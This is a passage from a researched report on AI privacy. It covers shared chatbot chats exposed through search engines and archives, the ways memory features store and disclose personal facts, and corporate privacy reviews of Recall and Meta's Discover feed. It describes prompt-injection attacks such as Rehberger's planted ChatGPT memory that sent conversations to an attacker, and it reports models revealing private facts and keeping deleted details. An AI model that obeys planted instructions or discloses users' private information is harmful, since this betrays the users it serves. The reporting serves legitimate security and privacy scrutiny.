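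The 8.1% figure may be much too low. Three privacy experts checked 200 of the chats and, by majority vote, found private information in 31 of the 117 that the model had marked as having none. The researchers did not choose the 200 chats to represent the whole collection, so this result can't be used to correct the rate. The model also flagged about twice as many locations as the experts did, often because it counted a city name as private. Location may therefore be less dominant than reported.

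The study cannot show how many chats contained work secrets, because its list has no category for confidential contracts or business plans. The list's only legal category is for case numbers, and it has no separate categories for religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. One of Digital Digging's examples was a story criticising Egypt's president, requested by someone who could be identified from the details. The request could put that person in danger even if it contained no name or address.

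Long chats were riskier. Of the 2% long enough for the researchers to split into parts, a fifth contained private information, and 60% of those disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. The researchers suggest that people may relax as they go on, or that complicated problems may need more detail. Someone who checks only the beginning of a long chat before sharing it is likely to miss the most private part.

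*ChatGPT Leaks* (Sanganeria, 2025) describes an analysis by the review site SafetyDetectives of a smaller sample of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations. According to Information Security Buzz, the analysis found that users "routinely" shared personal details, emotional disclosures and confidential material. "Routinely" suggests a rate higher than 8%, but the analysis covered only chats that users had made discoverable, and it may have used a broader definition of sensitive material.

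*sharetrawl* shows how much the definition matters. It used language models to label 243,997 chats for harmful content, and fewer than 1% received the privacy label. The labels also covered material such as misinformation and harassment, so the lower rate doesn't contradict the finding of Mollaeefar and colleagues.

All these samples consist of chats that people chose to share. *sharetrawl* warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Mollaeefar and colleagues expect unshared conversations to contain more private information, which seems likely. Researchers also find a link on a public forum more easily than one sent to a single friend, so their samples probably under-represent the people who had most reason to expect privacy.

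### One chat through five stages of removal

Suppose that in July 2025 a ChatGPT user shared a conversation about heating costs that also contained a question about debts. The user ticked the box for web searches by mistake. Google listed the page, the Internet Archive saved it, and a researcher downloaded it. The user then tries to remove it:

1. The user unticks the box. This withdraws permission for search engines to list the chat, but Google may keep showing it until its crawler visits again. Anyone with the link can still open the page.
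2. The user deletes the chat from their ChatGPT history. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* warned in 2025 that this did not delete the share link. The question about debts has disappeared from the user's own screen, but strangers can still read it.
3. The user finds the list of shared links under "Data controls" in the settings and deletes this one. The page on OpenAI's site stops working for everybody, though Google may still show an outdated result.
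4. Google removes the result. As MediaPost points out, this does not remove it from other search engines.
5. The user asks the Internet Archive and the researcher to delete their copies, which none of the earlier steps affected. Until they do, people can still read the whole conversation.

The third step does the most to stop new readers, but a user who has already deleted the chat may think nothing is left to do. The user may also have to repeat the fourth step with other search engines. TechSpot reported that Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo had listed the same Claude chats as Google in 2026. In August 2025, Meta was still allowing search engines to list shared Meta AI chats, according to a Business Insider report that Martin cites.

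### Copies in archives and datasets

Digital Digging wrote that people who knew a chat's original link could still find the chat in the Internet Archive. The julian-b.xyz author obtained lists of saved share links from the Archive itself, so people could find chats without already knowing their links.

Mark Graham, who directs the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that it would "probably honor" a request from OpenAI to exclude the shared chats, but that OpenAI had not made one. OpenAI was then removing chats from Google while leaving a larger collection publicly available in the Archive.

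Mollaeefar and colleagues later confirmed that outsiders could no longer find and list the links by the method they had used. They also promised to delete their collection after publishing the study. But in September 2026, *sharetrawl* still listed web archives among its sources, along with urlscan.io, a public database of scanned web addresses. Its use of urlscan.io supports the concern that security software can expose a private link that nobody has posted.

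*sharetrawl* holds 244,484 conversations from nine services, and its compilers update it weekly. They approve each access request by hand, and users must agree not to identify anyone in the chats. Anyone who wants a conversation removed can post its link on the dataset's discussion page. The compilers delete the conversation from the next weekly release and from all earlier versions.

This procedure is better than what many scraped collections offer, but people must first discover that their chat is in the dataset. Posting the link also draws attention to it, so it is safer to disable the link first. Researchers who have already downloaded the chat must delete their copies when notified, but the compilers cannot easily check that they do.

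Other copies have no procedure for requesting removal. According to *100,000 ChatGPT chats leaked via Google Search* (Gülen, 2025), the person who scraped nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations is anonymous, so the people in them don't know whom to ask for removal. Mishcon de Reya reported in August 2026 that copies of the exposed Claude chats were also circulating online.

### Evidence of harm

Reporters and researchers read and described some of these conversations, but the effects on the people in them are much less clear. None of these reports or studies identifies anyone who lost money, a job or their safety because a chat became public.

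The people reporters contacted described milder effects. Andrew Clifford, a British journalist whose Grok chats appeared in Google, told Martin he would be "a bit peeved" but that the chats contained nothing that shouldn't be there. A Claude user Martin identified from a work-related chat denied posting it online and asked to remain anonymous because of their job. The request suggests the user feared consequences at work, but Martin reported none.

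Exposed credentials create a more direct risk. The julian-b.xyz author found identifiers for Amazon cloud accounts and an access token for Replicate, a service that runs AI models. An Amazon identifier is useless without its secret key, but a working Replicate token could let a stranger use the account at the owner's expense. Exposing the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet is worse, because anyone who has the key can take the money and the owner usually can't reverse the transfer. None of the reports confirms that this happened.

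The OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classifies the exposure itself as harm. But the entry's explanation is AI-generated, and it is not evidence that anyone used the information against its owner.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance. A person who receives a convincing fraudulent email, or fails to get a job, has little chance of tracing it to a chat they shared a year earlier. The companies could use server logs to count how often people opened each shared page, but not to find out what those people did with what they read.

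## What do assistants expose when they remember or search personal data?

An assistant can reveal personal information to the wrong person or save it without being asked. In tests with fictional users, language models put a divorce case number in a message to an employer's benefits office and told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. Studies of real accounts found that ChatGPT had saved health information, often without the user requesting it. In another test, ChatGPT repeated some personal details two days after researchers deleted the chats and memories.

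### How a remembered fact reaches a new conversation

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and released it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The original version kept a list of short entries, such as the user's name or a dietary preference. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations. The newest version, which OpenAI calls improved memory, continually updates a summary of what it has learned about the user, though some users can switch back to the list.

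Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about poor sleep and mentions taking medication for depression. The fact could travel like this:

1. ChatGPT saves the medication as something that may be useful later. The user doesn't have to ask.
2. A month later, the user opens a new chat and asks for a message to their landlord about late rent.
3. ChatGPT looks for stored information that seems relevant to the request.
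4. The software adds what it finds to the model's prompt.
5. The model writes the message, and may give the depression as the reason for the late rent.

By the last step, the depression is one sentence among others in the prompt. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording that introduced memories to ChatGPT's model in September 2025. The instruction was that the facts "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", which encourages the model to use them but gives no guidance on who should see them.

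ChatGPT may list its sources, such as an old chat or a connected email, below an answer. This can help the user notice where a fact came from before sending a message that includes it, although OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

If users turn memory on, Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, carries their preferences and working habits from one task to the next, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Codex keeps the memories as text files on the user's computer, so the user can read or change everything in them, whereas ChatGPT's summary gives only a partial view.

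Most people get assistant memory without choosing it. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, checked seven services with memory, including Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and found that only Mistral's had it off by default.

### A true fact in the wrong setting

CIMemories tests whether models share remembered facts with the right people. A team at Meta's AI research laboratory created it based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

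The researchers invented 10 people, each with about 147 facts covering subjects such as health, money, work and relationships. Each person had around 46 messages to write, such as a loan application or a note to a landlord. For a typical message, about 7 facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. The researchers left out the rest because it was debatable whether they belonged in the message.

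GPT-5 sorted the facts while playing three kinds of people, from someone very protective of their privacy to someone unconcerned about it. The researchers kept only the judgements that all three agreed on. They then gave eight models each person's full set of memories and asked for every message five times. Another model checked the results and counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it completely.

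The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once when it should have withheld them. It ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that a model included in its message. GPT-4o had the lowest completeness, at 44%, so its low violation rate came partly from saying less in general.

This trade-off varies by model. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 included similar shares of the necessary facts, 59% and 57%, but Claude's violation rate was 44% and GPT-5's was 25%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it had also been used to label which facts were inappropriate.

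Violations accumulated as the models wrote more messages. With one task and one attempt, GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each task. A small chance of a mistake is enough to produce this kind of growth. If a model had a 1 in 400 chance of revealing a particular fact in each message, it would have a nearly 10% chance of revealing it at least once in 40 messages.

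For most users, the 9.6% is probably a better guide than the 25.1%, since people rarely ask for the same message five times and send every version. They may also remove an unwanted detail before sending if they notice it, but someone who asks an assistant to write to a bank may not want to spend time checking the message carefully.

GPT-5 was fairly good at picking the right subject but had trouble choosing which details to share. In messages to a university's financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. In stranger mistakes, one model told an emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus, and a request for a bank loan mentioned the applicant's weight loss.

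Telling the model to protect privacy had limited success. Stricter instructions made GPT-5 reveal fewer inappropriate facts but also leave out more necessary ones. Larger versions of Qwen-3 did better only up to a point. Having a model reason through a problem before answering reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness, so it seems more promising.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that additional training to make a model more helpful could make it worse at choosing which memories to use. Such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application because it has learned to offer whatever information it has.

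Companies have since replaced the models tested, so these results are not current failure rates for Claude or ChatGPT. The test also put every memory in the prompt, while ChatGPT looks for relevant ones, which should keep out many unrelated facts. This would help less in the late rent example, because depression could be relevant to why someone missed a payment, and the user might still not want the landlord to know.

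Violations on the benchmark also increased with the number of stored facts. When the researchers added facts that did not belong in a message, GPT-5 revealed more of them but included no more of the necessary ones. The same request therefore carries a greater privacy risk for a long-time user than for a new one.

People can also mix their personal and work data without realising it. Someone who joins an employer's ChatGPT Business workspace can merge their personal account with it. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ business version* explains that this moves all their conversations and memories into the workspace and cannot be undone. ChatGPT then keeps using the old memories, so a fact from a private chat about depression could appear in a draft for work. If they decline the merge, the two accounts stay separate.

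### Memories that nobody asked for

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT data of 80 people who had requested copies from OpenAI and donated them for research. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request to save anything.

The researchers searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. But missed requests are unlikely to explain such a high figure. The figure also fits OpenAI's policy, which allows ChatGPT to save, without being asked, details that may be useful.

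OpenAI had also said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. But 7% of the entries, about 144, contained what the GDPR calls special-category data, which includes health, religion and sexual orientation. The researchers found only 84 requests to save information of any kind, so even if all of them concerned sensitive information, around 60 of the sensitive entries were saved without a request.

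Health was the most common sensitive subject, and 35% of participants had health information in their assistant's memory. A language model did most of the sorting and agreed with human reviewers 74% of the time on a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Many revealing entries fell outside the legal categories. About half described the user's thoughts or feelings, such as a fear of failure when making major career decisions. Few people would want such details in a message to their manager, even though they are not health data in the usual sense.

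Saving such things automatically spares people from repeating themselves, and someone who mentions an allergy would probably like ChatGPT to remember it when suggesting dinner. Most entries also stayed close to the conversations, with 84% directly based on what the user had said. But the allergy and the fear of failure need different treatment, and the user's silence does not show that they wanted ChatGPT to keep either.

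In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella studied a larger collection and found 84 highly sensitive memories belonging to 46 users, on subjects such as addiction, domestic violence and immigration status. Family details appeared in 452 memories, or 3.7%, which implies a total of about 12,200 memories. The highly sensitive share is therefore roughly 0.7%, far below the 7% that Dash and colleagues found, probably because Garimella used a narrower category. Garimella points out that low percentages can still matter because memories build up for each user.

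Such studies depend on the records a company hands over. Jarin and colleagues instead tested the services directly in June and July 2026. They created two fictional people with 83 kinds of personal detail, from date of birth to drug use, and revealed those details in ordinary conversations on free accounts. The details were unusual enough that a correct answer later almost certainly came from the assistant's memory.

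The researchers then deleted the chats but left the separate memories in place. They checked any memory list the service offered, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each detail individually. ChatGPT's list showed 33 of the 83 details, the general question revealed 26, and the specific questions revealed 59.

The table shows the results for four of the five services. The second column counts a detail if it appeared in the list or if the assistant gave it when asked directly. The last column comes from a second test, in which the details were in pasted text that included words such as "remember".

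| Service | Stored after ordinary chats | Shown in the memory list | Stored after pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 44.6% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 47.0% |

Users can't correct or delete an entry they don't know about. OpenAI tells users that its summary is incomplete, but someone who finds nothing about their health there could still reasonably conclude that ChatGPT has kept no health information about them.

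The percentages do not show how much these services remember about a typical person, because the researchers put dozens of personal details into a few chats and used only two fictional people. The difference between what the assistants listed and what they could repeat is more informative, because both measurements came from the same accounts.

Models can also add guesses to what people have told them. In a small experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), leading models turned three facts about a person into more than 120 inferred ones over eight rounds of conversation. The prompt encouraged this growth by telling the models to keep earlier inferences, and the experiment did not test a commercial memory feature. But it shows how a profile could end up containing mostly things its subject never said.

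### Text that plants a memory or draws one out

The pasted-text test shows that an assistant may mistake words in a document for the user's own instructions. If someone pastes a forwarded email containing "remember that my surgery is on the 14th" and asks for a shorter version, the assistant could save the surgery date. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers, after ordinary chats, but it stored half of them after chats with pasted text.

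An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions for an AI system in a web page or document, and the system follows them as if they came from the user. The effect may end with the conversation if the system has no memory, but instructions saved to memory can affect every later conversation.

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, treating it as a model safety issue rather than a security problem, according to *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

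In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration of a more serious attack. A malicious page planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, including those in new conversations, to a server the attacker controlled. The user had to open the page with ChatGPT only once.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, about three months after that report, and Rehberger published the findings on 20 September. The fix blocked the route by which the data left, but websites and documents could still plant memories, so Rehberger advised users to check their saved memories regularly.

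OpenAI had known about that route since April 2023 and had partly closed it in the web version that December. It then released the Mac app in 2024 with the same weakness. Memory made the weakness much worse because one successful attack could now expose future conversations.

Other researchers later found new ways to carry out similar attacks. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a file that plants a lasting instruction in ChatGPT's memory when a user shares it. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including ways to extract private information from users' memories. These findings are all demonstrations by security researchers, not thefts from ordinary users, but they suggest that blocking one route of attack does not remove the underlying weakness.

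The risk increases when an assistant can act on its own. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to send messages to another person. Of the 83 stored details, 59 appeared in at least one email, although none had come up in the conversation that led to that email. These included a home address, a miscarriage and immigration status. Gemini protected identifiers much better, with a disclosure rate of about 10%.

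The researchers entered these prompts themselves, assuming an attacker could hide similar ones in harmless-looking text. The test shows what Gemini would send after such a prompt, but not how easily an attacker could deliver one. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants did not send emails on their own.

### Why deleting a chat may not delete the memory

If the user who mentioned depression wants ChatGPT to forget it, deleting the sleep conversation may not be enough, because ChatGPT may have stored the fact separately. The table shows what each control does, based on OpenAI and OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

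| What the user does | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | The conversation leaves the history | A saved memory from that chat |
| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise answers | The original chat, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
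| Turns off Reference chat history | OpenAI schedules information drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Turns off Memory | ChatGPT stops using memory for personalisation | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it back on |
| Disconnects an app, such as Gmail | ChatGPT can no longer read the app | Conversations that already used its contents |

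OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first gave the information, then remove it from any other source. Someone who mentioned a diagnosis in five conversations would have to find and delete all five.

Keeping memories separate from chats lets people clear out old conversations without losing useful preferences. But deleting a chat removes only the conversation, while users may expect ChatGPT to forget what was in it as well. When a user deletes a chat, ChatGPT could show any memories that came from it and offer to delete them too.

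Jarin and colleagues also tested deleting both the chats and the memories. They waited 48 hours, then asked about each detail again. ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 27% of its answers, down from 35% when only the chats had been deleted. Copilot barely changed, from 25% to 24%. Claude fell from 10% to below 1%, and Gemini from 10% to zero.

These figures cover details from ordinary chats. After the pasted-text test, Copilot repeated only 2% and Gemini 8%, so the same service performed differently across tests. The details that ChatGPT repeated after deletion included a bowel disease and drug use.

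The 48-hour wait is too short to show that a service keeps deleted memories permanently. OpenAI says changes can take time to spread through its systems, and it allows up to 30 days for some deletions. A second test after 30 days could have shown whether deletion was slow or had failed. The result still matters to someone who deletes a memory because another person is about to use the computer.

ChatGPT users can avoid creating a memory by starting a temporary chat. The chat may still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before it begins. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat that ChatGPT may draw on in future.

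### Memory built from browsing

A chat assistant can remember a fact only after the user types it, but an assistant built into a browser can learn from what the user reads. OpenAI released such a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for the Mac in October 2025.

With the user's permission, OpenAI's Atlas browser summarised web pages on the company's servers and kept "facts and insights" from them, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT just came out with its own web browser* (2025). For example, it might remember that someone had an upcoming trip and preferred a particular airline. ChatGPT could use those memories in other conversations. OpenAI said Atlas should not remember passwords, addresses, bank details or medical records.

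Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tested what OpenAI's Atlas browser remembers. It kept a memory about registering for sexual and reproductive health services through Planned Parenthood Direct, and another that included a real doctor's name. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) noted that prosecutors have used such searches against people in American states that restrict abortion.

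OpenAI told Axios that it had improved its systems and that Atlas was not intended to remember details of a user's medical care. Cohen's test does not show how often this happened, but it does show a problem with defining sensitive information by document type, because a clinic's registration page can reveal the same thing as a medical record.

Atlas let users exclude websites and delete individual memories. Clearing the browsing history was also supposed to clear the memories from the same period. Atlas kept its memory list separate from ChatGPT's, so someone who wanted to remove a subject completely might have to check both.

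OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing functions into ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* tells users what to do about their bookmarks, tabs, history and cookies, but does not explain what happens to their browser memories.

### Memory built from screen activity

Chronicle, an optional feature added to Codex, builds memories from the user's screen, so a programmer can ask about "this error" without explaining which program produced it. Chronicle and Windows Recall both monitor the screen, but they store data differently.

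Recall keeps its snapshots on the PC and encrypts them. Chronicle sends selected screenshots and the text in them to OpenAI's servers, which summarise them into memories. OpenAI's *Chronicle* states that the company does not use the screenshots for training, and does not keep them afterwards unless the law requires it. Chronicle saves the memories on the user's computer as unencrypted text files, which OpenAI warns other programs can read.

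Malware running as the same user could therefore copy the summaries without waiting for a fingerprint check. The summaries contain less than a full archive of screenshots, but the important parts have already been picked out. Readable text gave a thief a similar advantage in the first version of Recall.

While Chronicle is running, it deletes screenshots from the computer once they are more than six hours old, according to OpenAI's documentation. Some might remain longer if the user closes Chronicle. The summaries stay until someone deletes them.

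OpenAI is unusually direct about these risks. It calls Chronicle a research preview, limits it to Mac users with an expensive subscription, and tells them to pause it before viewing sensitive material. It also warns that Codex may follow malicious instructions on a web page on the screen, which is how Rehberger's planted memory began. Other people in a video meeting have less control. OpenAI tells users not to record others without consent, but those people depend on the user remembering to ask them or pause the feature.

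In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Computer History, the Mac feature that reviewers compared with Recall. *ChatGPT kann sich künftig merken, was ihr am Mac macht* (Ben, 2026) reports that the feature builds a timeline from apps and websites the user selects, and that it no longer relies on screenshots. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it records clicks, keystrokes and app switches, and that its memory files are also unencrypted.

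Dropping screenshots removes pictures of other people's messages, but a record of keystrokes can reveal things that a screenshot of a finished email would not, such as an angry sentence the writer deleted before sending it. Computer History was unavailable in the UK and the European Economic Area when it launched, as Chronicle had been in the EU and the UK.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

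An assistant can also expose information that isn't in its memory, by searching places it should not. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions by searching a worker's emails, documents and messages. Organisations can label an email confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from using anything with that label.

In early 2026 the rule failed for the Sent Items and Drafts email folders, and Copilot Chat summarised confidential messages in them. The rule appears to have worked elsewhere. Microsoft blamed a "code issue", according to service notice CW1226324, quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

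Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued the notice on 3 February. By 10 February it was distributing a fix and expected to finish by 24 February. The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days for some customers. It may have begun before customers noticed it, although some reports treat 21 January as the start date. Office365ITPros asked whether the error had always existed or had arrived with a later change.

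Microsoft told the technology column CyberGuy, published by WFMD, that the affected emails were ones users had written themselves. This fault is much less serious than one that showed employees each other's confidential messages. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumed that Copilot could also read the rest of an email thread, including messages from other people, but the user would normally have had access to those already.

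Even so, this counts as a privacy failure, because a control that organisations had set did not work. A law firm might use the label to keep a client's case away from AI systems, whoever asks the question. A lawyer could also have copied Copilot's summary into a document for a wider audience without realising it drew on a confidential email.

After the fix had arrived, Office365ITPros tested the rule by sending a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. An administrator could run the same check in a few minutes, but would need to try it in every folder.

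Microsoft had not said how many customers the fault affected, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*. Copilot had about 15 million paid users at the time, but only organisations that used these labels and rules could have lost this protection.

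## How did these features get through internal review?

No company appears to have published a pre-launch privacy review of any of these features, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers missed a problem, accepted it, objected and were overruled, or never saw the feature. The companies' documents establish a few facts, and reporters with sources inside Microsoft and Meta add more. The rest is inference from how the products turned out. The evidence is best for Recall, which Microsoft developed so secretly that few people had a chance to find its flaws.

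### Recall and the promise to put security first

In November 2023 Microsoft began a company-wide security programme called the Secure Future Initiative. In spring 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, published its findings on an attack from the previous summer in which hackers read customers' email. The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul" (quoted in Warren, *Microsoft’s embarrassing Recall*).

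Microsoft responded on 3 May 2024. In *Security above all else*, its head of security, Bell (2024), promised to put security ahead of all other features, design it into every product, switch protections on by default and make part of senior leaders' pay depend on progress. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, the chief executive, Nadella, told employees that if security conflicted with another priority, including new features, they should "Do security".

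Seventeen days later, Microsoft announced Recall, which kept an unencrypted database and recorded by default. Neither choice fit what Bell had promised. Microsoft couldn't have rebuilt the storage in seventeen days, but it could have postponed the announcement, and the initiative was already six months old.

### Who tested the first version

Tom Warren of The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Xbox delivered and Windows scrambles to secure Recall* that Microsoft created Recall before the security initiative, developed it in secret and did not test it publicly with Windows Insiders. He wrote that the company later found some of the security problems itself and had spent "recent months" working on changes.

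If this is right, Microsoft took orders for the new computers knowing that Recall needed more work. It may have expected to finish in time. But Warren reported that PC makers already had the final Windows code for their machines, which made late changes harder. The account also makes Microsoft look fairly good, since it means the company noticed the problems before its critics did, and Warren's sources may have had reasons to present it that way.

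Microsoft also limited testing among its own staff. Employees who wanted to try Recall had to join a programme that was hard to get into, according to Windows Central's *A PR disaster* (2024). The reporter, Zac Bowden, wrote that Microsoft kept Recall secret because it wanted a big reveal on 20 May and wanted the feature to be exclusive to Copilot+ PCs. A public test on existing computers would have shown that Recall worked quite well without the new hardware.

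Although Bowden had already spoiled the surprise by revealing Recall's existence in December 2023, the secrecy kept the software from security researchers until Microsoft released a Windows preview containing part of it. People then added leaked AI components and switched Recall on, which Warren says caught the Windows team off guard.

Microsoft did some internal testing of Recall. In its 7 June post, it described employees who used Recall to find a presentation or go back over an online course, and others who excluded messaging apps and Teams calls from the snapshots. So Microsoft knew before the launch that some of its staff did not want their conversations recorded. It did not say in the post whether anyone had tried to steal the data.

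Wider testing would probably have caught smaller faults too. Warren tried an early version of Recall and found that it kept recording YouTube if the user excluded the site by its full address, but not if the user typed only "youtube.com". A few thousand volunteers would probably have found this fault in a week. Microsoft may have fixed it later.

### Did anyone review Recall's security?

In July 2024 an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's business customers, wrote that Microsoft appeared to have developed Recall without any security review of its design, operation or deployment (Cherry, 2024, *Recall Recalled*). Cherry inferred this from the result. But one of Bowden's readers found it hard to believe that Microsoft could have worked on such a polished feature for months without anybody checking its security.

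Another possibility is that reviewers examined Recall and approved it on the reasoning Microsoft used in 2026, when it declined to treat Hagenah's attack as a vulnerability. Applied strictly, that reasoning could have led a reviewer to conclude that an account running malware was already compromised, so leaving a file unencrypted in the owner's folder made no difference. No public evidence shows that a reviewer argued this in 2024, but it would explain how a company with many security experts could announce such a design.

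Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the nearest thing to an official explanation when he testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 13 June 2024, the day Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch. According to Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT* of the hearing, Smith said that Microsoft had relied too heavily on its security experts and had not done enough to make security part of everyone's job. He called Recall "a great lesson" and said that whoever creates such a feature needs to think about its security.

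This is close to an admission that Recall's developers had not thought about it enough. It leaves out whether they had asked the experts for help, which the secrecy may have made difficult. Smith also told the committee that Microsoft had designed Recall to be off by default, but that had been the design for only six days.

Smith argued that Microsoft still had time to get Recall right because the feature had not launched. Warren replied that outside researchers had forced Microsoft to speed up the changes, and that without the leaked copies Recall would almost certainly have shipped on 18 June as planned. The dates support Warren, since Microsoft announced the changes a week after Beaumont's first account of the theft and eleven days before the planned launch.

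### What the September 2024 list shows

Microsoft listed three reviews when it described the rebuilt Recall in September 2024. Two included penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

| Review | What Microsoft disclosed | What Microsoft left out |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews and penetration tests by an internal security team | The work took "months" | When it began and what the team found |
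| Independent design review and penetration test | An outside security company did the work | The company's name, the date and the results |
| Responsible AI impact assessment | It covered risks, harms and remedies under six principles, one of them privacy and security | The date and which risks it identified |

This is a serious list of checks for a consumer feature, and involving an outside company addresses part of the complaint about secrecy. But Microsoft published the list 16 weeks after it announced the first changes to Recall, so the months of testing could all have come after the criticism. The list is therefore not evidence that the May version had any of these reviews.

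It also does not prove that the May version had none, though Microsoft's June post is weak evidence of that. In the post, Microsoft defended Recall against the charge of carelessness by describing the security chip, the fingerprint and face recognition, and its internal testing. It did not mention a penetration test, an outside review or an impact assessment, though it would have had good reason to if it had already completed one.

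In an undated article about using Recall in its own offices, Microsoft says the Windows team asked the company's IT department to test the feature after early users said it needed better controls. One of the first problems the department raised was that Recall could capture passwords and other credentials, and it helped build the software that leaves them out. Microsoft also says it had focused on consumers when Recall first launched. The IT department seems to have joined the project late and quickly noticed a risk that the first version had handled only with a warning in its FAQ.

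The rebuilt version went through all three reviews, and Hagenah could still collect decrypted snapshots from it. The reviewers may have missed the weakness in the Recall window or accepted it, since Microsoft already described that window as untrusted. Outsiders cannot tell which without the reports.

### Meta's legally required reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to review its products for privacy. The agency, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in 2019 that Meta, then called Facebook, had broken an earlier privacy order and had, among other things, misrepresented how much control users had over their data. The company accepted the stricter 2020 order without admitting or denying most of the allegations.

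Facebook's settlement order with the FTC requires the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and document its risk assessments and safeguards. If it identifies another procedure that would reduce a risk but decides against it, it must record why. The FTC said when it announced the settlement that Facebook must carry out a privacy review of "every new or modified product, service, or practice" before introducing it.

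The Discover feed was a new product, so if Meta followed the order, somebody reviewed it before April 2025 and recorded the decision. That record could show whether Meta expected people to post by mistake, but it is not public.

Meta was changing its review process at about the same time. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by NPR in May 2025, describes internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Until then, human assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. In the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met the requirements.

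Human reviewers still examine some projects, such as those that carry new risks or whose product teams ask for more advice. EMARKETER cites a report in The Information that privacy staff might no longer have authority over decisions to delay a launch.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions for users in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

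Former employees disagreed about the plan. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need it, provided people checked the results. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, warned that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

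Krieger's objection is the stronger one for a feature like Discover. The product team fills in the questionnaire that helps determine whether a person ever looks at the project. A team that thinks its Share button is clear has no reason to report it as a risk.

None of this shows that automation caused the accidental posts. Meta expanded the new process through April and May 2025, and Discover launched at the end of April, so the company may have reviewed it under the old rules. Even under the new rules, a public feed of chatbot conversations was unusual enough that it should have gone to a human reviewer, and if it did, people approved the design that confused so many users.

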